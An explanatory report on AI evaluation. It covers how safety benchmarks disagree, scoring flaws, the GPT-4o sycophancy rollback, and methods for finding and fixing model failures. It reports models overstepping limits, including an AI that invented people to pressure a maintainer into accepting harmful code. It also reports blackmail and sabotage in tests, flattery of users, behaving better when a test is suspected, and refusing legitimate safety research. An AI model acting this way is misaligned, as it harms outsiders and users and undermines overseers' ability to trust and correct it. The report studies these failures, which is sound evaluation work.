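Models that scored high on difficult mathematics also had real mathematical ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and notes that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The answers to those problems could not have been in a benchmark or the training data. Kelly and colleagues, whose exam collects embarrassing mistakes, begin by acknowledging such achievements. They include AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

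The overall index also predicted some abilities it does not test, as expected if the scores share a general factor. Its two leading models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, took the top two places in a human-judged test of building interactive 3D scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first in an early robotics test, with 79 points to Fable's 75. The index predicted performance less well for coding agents, where GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra despite scoring five points higher on the index.

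GPT-6.2 Astra was also the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam. Someone who chose it for its index rank could rightly expect fewer mistakes on easy questions, but would need to check the separate hallucination rate to learn how often it guesses.

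## Do safety scores reveal what capability scores miss?

Safety tests can reveal failures that capability scores miss, but a single safety score can also hide failures. A model that ranks near the top of one safety benchmark can rank near the bottom of another, and some scoring rules reward a system that cannot distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour. In a test in July 2026, one AI model tried to deceive a real programmer into accepting harmful code. When researchers later asked it about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would harm real people.

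### Why safety needs its own tests

A safety test has to find out what a model will do, as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains, while a capability test measures what it can do. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models.) A model that can repair a program can usually sabotage one too, so a buyer can't tell from a high programming score which to expect.

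*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined how well general capability predicts behaviour. It measured capability by combining scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, then calculated rank correlations, which range from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, with 0 meaning no relationship. Among 20 models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success on multi-step retail tasks. Among 21 models, it correlated at −0.44 with safety in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, so more capable models tended to behave somewhat worse.

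That second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers widened the group to 40 models, so it is weak evidence that capability makes models behave badly. The stronger finding is that behaviour varied widely, in ways nobody could have predicted from MMLU scores. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85 per cent of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1 per cent. Even among the more capable models in the wider group, safety scores in these scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 1.00.

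### Three benchmarks, three rankings

Wang and colleagues then asked whether one safety benchmark could substitute for another. They ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser.

In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether a model falls for prompt injection, which means obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it is working on. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few to compare, but 18 completed the other three tests. The table shows five of those 18. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher scores are safer. Specificity is the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe.

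| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Nova-Pro | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Wang and colleagues give the median correlation between benchmarks as 0.22. Their results for the 18 models imply correlations of about 0.39 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, and −0.22 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The published median seems to have been calculated without the minus sign on the last correlation, so the benchmarks agree even less than 0.22 suggests.

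Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst specificity. AgentHarm counts a harmful task that a model tries and fails to complete as safe, so some of that score may reflect incompetence. Its InjecAgent score is also uncertain, because only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. The score would be 0.12 if all the invalid outputs counted as successful attacks and 0.74 if they all counted as safe. The makers of the infant formula without thiamine also had to interpret a missing result, and they treated it as a pass.

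The benchmarks can correlate weakly without being faulty because they measure different behaviour, just as a test for thiamine need not predict how much vitamin C a food contains. But reporting one benchmark's score as an agent's "safety" is a mistake.

A test can still predict results on a closely related one. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.97, 19 models) with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with the blackmail scenarios was only 0.13.

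Small groups of models can also produce correlations that disappear when more models are added. Across the first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

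### How a scoring rule can reward suspicion of everything

R-Judge's headline score is F1, a common measure of how well a system detects something. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the system catches:

F1 = (2 × unsafe records caught) ÷ ((2 × unsafe records caught) + false alarms + unsafe records missed)

Safe records that the system correctly labels safe, called true negatives, do not appear in the formula. Suppose a test has 50 unsafe records and 50 safe ones. A careful system catches 25 of the unsafe records and correctly clears 48 of the safe ones, with two false alarms. Its F1 is

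(2 × 25) ÷ ((2 × 25) + 2 + 25) = 0.65

A system that labels everything unsafe catches all 50 but raises 50 false alarms:

(2 × 50) ÷ ((2 × 50) + 50 + 0) = 0.67

It scores best without distinguishing unsafe records from safe ones. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of unsafe records caught and the share of safe records cleared.

| System | F1 | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
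| Catches half the unsafe records, clears nearly all the safe ones | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Labels everything unsafe | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Labels everything safe | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last row shows that specificity is no better as the only score.

In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. Labelling everything unsafe therefore gives an F1 of (2 × 0.527) ÷ (1 + 0.527), or 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini, which had the highest specificity, scored only 0.702. If 90 per cent of the records were unsafe, the same approach of labelling everything unsafe would score 0.947.

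The choice of score also changes how strongly safety seems to correlate with capability. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA, but specificity correlated at only 0.16 and 0.07. The difference comes from recall, which only balanced accuracy includes. In this group, the more capable models were better at recognising danger but hardly better at avoiding false alarms about harmless behaviour. A developer who reported only balanced accuracy could therefore present a general gain in capability as progress on safety, even if false alarms stayed as common as before.

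### Contradictory results for newer models

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) tested 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target, so higher scores are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm (per cent) | AgentDojo (per cent) | InjecAgent (per cent) | ODCV-Bench (per cent) |
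|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92 | 42 | 16 |

The researchers measured agreement between the benchmarks with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models identically. W was 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. Four random rankings would average about 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest rules on ODCV-Bench, yet by the researchers' count it obeyed every planted instruction on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo.

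The AgentDojo figures need checking before anyone relies on these reversals. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, but three leading models apparently failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. The attacks may simply differ. But if the AgentDojo scale was reversed by mistake, those three models resisted every attack on both tests, and Grok would be the least safe of the 11 models on all four. Li and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is genuine because models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but the rankings would be just as similar on a reversed scale. Llama 4 Maverick fits this explanation less well, because it would then be fairly safe on AgentDojo but by far the worst on InjecAgent.

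InjecAgent also contributed little to the ranking, because 10 of the 12 models scored zero. Even without AgentDojo, some models did well on one benchmark and badly on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on AgentHarm but second worst on ODCV-Bench, while Llama 4 Maverick did worst on InjecAgent but second best on ODCV-Bench.

Li and colleagues also catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found none designed mainly to test whether a model behaves consistently when someone rewords a task. Nine of the benchmarks cover the risks of several agents working together, but all nine use simplified test environments and limited tools.

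### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Developers can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Combining both into a single score means setting how many needless refusals count as much as one harmful answer.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A cautious model answers five of the harmful requests and refuses 90 of the harmless ones. A permissive model answers 20 harmful requests and refuses nine harmless ones. If a harmful answer counts w times as much as a needless refusal, their total penalties are

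cautious model = 5w + 90

permissive model = 20w + 9

The cautious model has the lower penalty only if w is more than 5.4. A weight of 2 might suit requests for rude jokes, and a weight of 1,000 might be too low for help with a biological weapon.

A safety score that leaves out needless refusals gives them a weight of zero. If a test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets full marks. In Li and colleagues' catalogue, 24 of the 40 benchmarks report safety alone, and only one explicitly measures needless refusal.

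Testing whether models refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones can separate models that look alike on one of these measures. Wang and colleagues ran XSTest, which includes harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Every model refused at least 83 per cent of the harmful prompts, but Claude 3 Haiku also refused 60 per cent of the harmless ones and o3-mini refused 30 per cent, while the others refused 15 per cent or less. Claude 3 Haiku came second on AgentHarm, though across the group AgentHarm scores showed no relation to needless refusal.

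Refusals can also obstruct safety work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in legitimate research.

The benchmark's designer usually chooses the weights, often without saying so. Only two of the 40 benchmarks weight failures by severity. In the rest, an agent that sends an unnecessary notification may lose as many points as one that transfers $10,000 to the wrong account.

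Another approach is to let users choose. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), designed for the European Union's code of practice on AI, combines a safety score s with a capability score c from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It treats capability as a source of risk:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, and another has 60 and 30. The first model leads by 80 to 60 when w is 0. The second leads by 65 to 57 when w is 0.5 and by 70 to 40 when w is 1. Because w is adjustable, readers can see how much the result depends on it, but a company can also publish whichever value makes its model look best.

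### Asking about conduct and testing it

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which they had to find protected data on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, a model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

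In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and an error in some instructions implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. That error cannot be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. But the conditions were unusual, so the rate of nine runs in 43 is weak evidence of how often the model would act this way in ordinary use.

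During the exercise, Mythos 5 had described its targets as invented characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that mistake explained the attack. They took the model's progress summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

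With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs. Ignorance therefore cannot fully explain the attack, since the model could draw the right conclusion from the same information when asked.

A questionnaire would have given Mythos 5 a good mark for judgement and missed the attacks. One likely reason is that a direct question draws attention to the harm, while a long and difficult task does not. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues studied, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file meant for an AI coding assistant,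 even though many human programmers use these assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported continuing the attack. They suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm it.

In R-Judge, models judge records of other agents, so the benchmark, like a questionnaire, doesn't measure how the models themselves act. Mori's trial of army rations had a similar gap because it never measured beriberi.

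Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models.

### Did the newer models improve?

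Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it stopped before that point.

| Model | Attempted delivery (per cent of runs) | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
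| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Harmful or out of bounds |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared attacks and mostly stopped because it expected them to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might succeed. Opus 5.5 never got as far as developing an attack.

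Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also remarked much more often that they might be in a test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in actual use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations. Vorderman kept his rice sampling in Java's prisons secret to avoid a similar problem.

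Another reason GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge is that in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, which they were. Its 32 per cent figure may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people. The researchers still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real.

### The case for a single verdict

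Buyers and regulators who have forty separate scores for a model still have to decide whether to use it or allow it on the market. Engineers in other fields have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a vehicle's ability to notice hazards a single score from 0 to 1, so that people can compare systems easily. It sorts the scores into five classes, the lowest of which means a high risk of a fatal accident. But the score is a weighted average of two parts, so a good result on one can partly offset a failure in the other.

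A minimum threshold for each hazard avoids this and still gives a single verdict. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1-nano averages 0.72 across R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and Nova-Pro averages 0.66. A buyer who required at least 0.5 on each would accept Nova-Pro but reject GPT-4.1-nano, which scored 0.42 on AgentHarm. A real threshold for harmful tasks would be much stricter, but a pass would still mean that the model had met the minimum for every hazard.

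*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industry, scores advice for usefulness only if it first passes checks on matters such as safety, procedure and the reliability of sensor readings. A persuasive explanation cannot make up for a failed check. The framework also records which check failed first, so an operator can see whether the failures cluster in a few situations.

Thresholds must also limit needless refusals, or a model could pass by refusing everything. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that a pass or fail can be useful when the cut-off is well justified and the test measures something stable enough to support it. He objects to labels that merge different failures. If the only labels are "refused" and "answered", readers can't tell whether a model was safe, overcautious, incapable or confused.

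No common set of thresholds exists yet. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies for *EvalSafetyGap* and found no broad safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently to the leading models. They recommend reporting capability, behaviour under pressure and openness about governance separately, not as one safety score. Li and colleagues propose a shared set of eight to ten benchmarks, along with needless-refusal rates and severity weights. Any such list can still omit a hazard, as OpenAI's release tests did in 2025 when an overly flattering version of GPT-4o passed them.

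Rare failures also make a strict threshold hard to check. If a model attacks in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the model would have to behave in those runs as it does in deployment.

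## Does testing for an AI failure separately correct it?

A separate test can reveal a failure, but the developer still has to change the model and check whether the change works outside the test. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The company withdrew the update within days and promised to add such tests. Its next major model did better on them, but a later study found that language models in general had become more likely to agree with users.

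### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One was a new reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward was based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

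| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
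| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | No result |

OpenAI already knew about the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it that could stop a release. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers were not told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

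The fault may even have improved ChatGPT's results in the user trial. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace, yet they trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again. If ChatGPT's users reacted the same way, a larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely.

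A few testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

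OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to offer some users an early version. Restoring the old model removed the fault but did not show that OpenAI could train a new model without it.

### Did newer models flatter users less?

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was much less sycophantic than the most recent GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages that might prompt flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, about 64 per cent lower, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy became 69 per cent less common in replies to free users and 75 per cent less common in replies to paying ones.

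The real conversations are the stronger evidence, because OpenAI had not written them to resemble its test. But OpenAI called those results preliminary, and it designed, ran and reported both measurements itself. The baseline was also a later version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI had withdrawn.

Some users then found GPT-5 too formal, so OpenAI made it warmer. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's announcement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The developer who wrote the post complained that "Great question!" had started appearing where it hadn't before. One complaint is weak evidence against the tests, but it shows why AI companies have to keep testing for a failure after fixing it, since users may ask for some of the old behaviour back.

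In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a further update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, had reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI also published new test sets, including one for emotional reliance, which its release process had not tested for in April.

Outside research was less encouraging. The *Science* study compared 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek with people who had answered the same requests for advice. By Lee's reading of the press reports, people endorsed what the user had done 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so about 88 per cent of the time, a difference of 49 percentage points. The researchers also used some 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum, chosen because most commenters had blamed the writer. The models took the writer's side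 in 51 per cent of them. Because of that selection, and because commenters can be wrong, the 51 per cent is best read as a sign that models often miss what most readers see. The study doesn't show whether newer models were better than older ones.

Another Stanford study tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that nearly half of these weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a scientific paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

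These results can all be true because OpenAI compared two of its own models, while the Stanford study covered models from many companies. The tests also measure different behaviour. A model might stop praising bad business plans and still tell someone that they were right to cut off their sister. Sycophancy fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on OpenAI's tests, but there is no good evidence that it fell across the industry.

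### Looking for failures that have no test

User reports exposed the GPT-4o update's flattery in about two days. They can also reveal failures too rare for a release test to catch. If each of 500 million weekly users sent one message, a fault in one reply per 100,000 would occur 5,000 times a week. But users can report a fault only after they encounter it, and they are unlikely to complain about flattery they enjoy.

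An open-ended audit looks for misconduct across many situations instead of scoring answers to a fixed set of questions. Anthropic first ran such an audit during training in 2025, on its Claude 4 models. The audit found that the models were easier to manipulate with harmful instructions and sometimes behaved badly when given tools and a goal. In fictional scenarios, for example, a model might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic had built tests for blackmail, auditors kept finding new forms of misconduct. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four cases from July 2026, in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers.

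Researchers have automated parts of this search. Bohacek and colleagues describe AutoDetect, in which three AI agents look for a model's weaknesses and succeed more than half the time. They also describe EvalTree, which sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of abilities and flags the branches where a model does badly. EvalTree can reveal a weakness that the total score dilutes, but it cannot find one that none of the questions test.

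### Rating the demands of each question

A method called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, is meant to explain why a model fails a question and predict which others it will fail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They wrote 18 scales for what a question can demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or awareness of what one does not know. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

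GPT-4o rated every question on every scale. Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of its ratings against ratings that five people had agreed on, and the two sets correlated at 0.86 on average. They then ran 15 models on all the questions.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure is more likely to come from the ability in question. They work out how often the model succeeds at each level and fit a falling curve to the results. A standard form for such a curve is

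chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s × (d − a)))

Here d is the level of demand, s is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If s were 0.7, it would correctly answer about 71 per cent of level 3 questions and 38 per cent of level 5 questions.

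This ability figure depends less on the mix of questions than an ordinary score does. Llama answered 62 per cent of the selected science questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times each would lower Llama's score to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3.

The 18 abilities form a profile, which Zhou and colleagues illustrate with a simplified example of four. In it, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strength in the third cannot make up for this. Comparing the averages would suggest the opposite, since the model's abilities average 2.25 and the question's demands only 1.25.

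For more accurate predictions, the researchers trained a separate program for each model that uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. They scored these programs by AUROC, the chance that a program gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would using the model's average accuracy as the estimate, because every question would get the same estimate. The table compares ADeLe with a language model that the researchers trained to predict success directly from the question's wording.

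| Questions to predict | AUROC from ADeLe's ratings | AUROC from the trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | Much lower |

ADeLe's estimates were also close to the true success rates, with an average error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks, so the method is useful for choosing which model to give a job. But an AUROC of 0.75 means that, when comparing a right answer with a wrong one, the program rates the wrong one as more likely to be right a quarter of the time. That is too often for a decision about one dangerous task. Prediction accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for models that reason at length, which are the most like today's leading systems. The strongest models also succeeded fairly often at level 5, so the battery had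 too few questions hard enough to find their limits.

ADeLe can also show what a benchmark leaves out. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are said to measure with what their questions demanded, and found no overlap for nine of them. The standard was strict, because a benchmark counted as measuring an ability only if its questions covered a wide range of difficulty. TimeQA's questions do involve time, for instance, but nearly all are similarly hard. Most of the benchmarks required little or no reasoning about space or other people's minds.

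The method would not have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, though, because its 18 scales don't cover such tendencies. Zhou and colleagues say that others could add scales for them, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure them. Someone would still have to think of sycophancy before writing a scale for it.

### Looking inside the model for gaps

Bohacek and colleagues' competency-gap method uses concepts that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's internal activity, so a person does not need to list the abilities in advance. Another AI system labels each concept, for example as cooking times or polite refusal.

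The method records how strongly each concept is active, on average, while the model reads a question. To find gaps in a benchmark, it divides the concept's total activity across all the questions by the average total across all concepts. A result of 1 means typical coverage, and a result near 0 means the benchmark barely covers the concept. The 314 missing concepts among ten benchmarks came from this calculation.

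To find gaps in the model, the method weights each result by how active the concept was:

concept score = sum of (result × activity) ÷ sum of activity

Suppose a model fails a question on which a concept has an activity of 0.8, then passes two others on which it has 0.2 and 0. The model's accuracy is 67 per cent, but its score for the concept is

((0 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.2) + (1 × 0)) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2

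The method then averages the concept's scores across benchmarks, giving each benchmark equal weight.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the best-scoring concepts included programming and expressing a commitment to help. The worst-scoring included politely rejecting inappropriate requests and keeping professional boundaries. Bohacek and colleagues take this as a sign of sycophancy, which researchers had already documented by other means. The method also detected known trouble with dates, palindromes and addition.

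Recovering known weaknesses is encouraging but is a lenient check. The tool has more than 45,000 concepts for this model, so someone looking for familiar faults near the bottom of the list has a good chance of finding some. Low scores on questions that involve refusal are also only indirect evidence of flattery. The method did better on SWE-Bench, a software repair benchmark, where anyone can check its result. It showed that the benchmark barely covered compilers or computer security, and none of the 12 software projects in SWE-Bench is a compiler or a security tool.

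The concept scores are fairly stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.014 across 100 repeats of the analysis that each left out a random fifth of the questions. But a low score can mean only that a concept tends to appear in hard questions, because the method doesn't correct for difficulty as ADeLe does. The method also can't detect a concept that the model hasn't learned at all, which might be the most serious gap.

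### Training on the test

Finding a specific failure in a model does not correct it, just as measuring the vitamins in a food does not add any. The most direct fix is to train the model on cases like the ones it failed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried this at Anthropic on the fault that the 2025 audit had found.

Researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22 per cent of them. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples and measured the size of each set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

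| Training examples | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22 |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar situations in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 | 3 |
| A larger set with explanations | 85 | About 1 |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 | About 1 |

The last two repairs worked equally well on this test. But training on similar situations did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of conduct. The model trained on advice did best in the audit, even though its training examples were much less like the test. They were ordinary conversations in which a person had the dilemma and the AI had no tools and no decision of its own to make.

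Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can leave developers worse off, because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The test had lost much of its value, even though the developers, unlike the suppliers who added melamine to milk, did not intend to cheat.

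The explanations in the examples seem to have mattered more than the good behaviour they showed. Claude wrote the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour on the test was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

The researchers traced the original fault mainly to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools and so had not taught the model how to behave when it could act. Adding descriptions of tools to those conversations helped, even though the model never needed to use the tools. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, and cut the rate of blackmail in another experiment from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

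These results come mostly from small and medium-sized models, and the researchers do not fully understand why some methods worked better than others. They also tried many sets of examples and used the blackmail test to compare them, so the best score on that test may be partly luck, even if none of the examples resemble it. The audit is therefore better evidence than the fall from 22 to about 1 per cent.

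By May 2026 Anthropic had used these methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. Two months later its Mythos 5 model tried to slip harmful code into a real software project. Mythos 5 had probably received the improved training, which evidently did not carry over to a long and difficult cybersecurity exercise.

In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads the same company's research on what happens inside its models. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found a kind of training that carried over further than the obvious one, but did not show that it carried over everywhere. Still, Lindsey's judgement is a reason to assume that a repair is narrow until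 someone has tested it more widely.

### When a failure counts as corrected

A developer who says that a failure is fixed should be able to point to a test that was kept out of training. The test should differ from the training examples in form as well as wording, as the audit did in Anthropic's experiments. For sycophancy, a company could train on factual disagreements and then test whether the model takes the user's side in family quarrels. If developers use the test scores to choose between versions of the model, they will need another held-out test for the final version. An outside group should run the test where possible, because measurements of sycophancy by others have differed so much from OpenAI's own.

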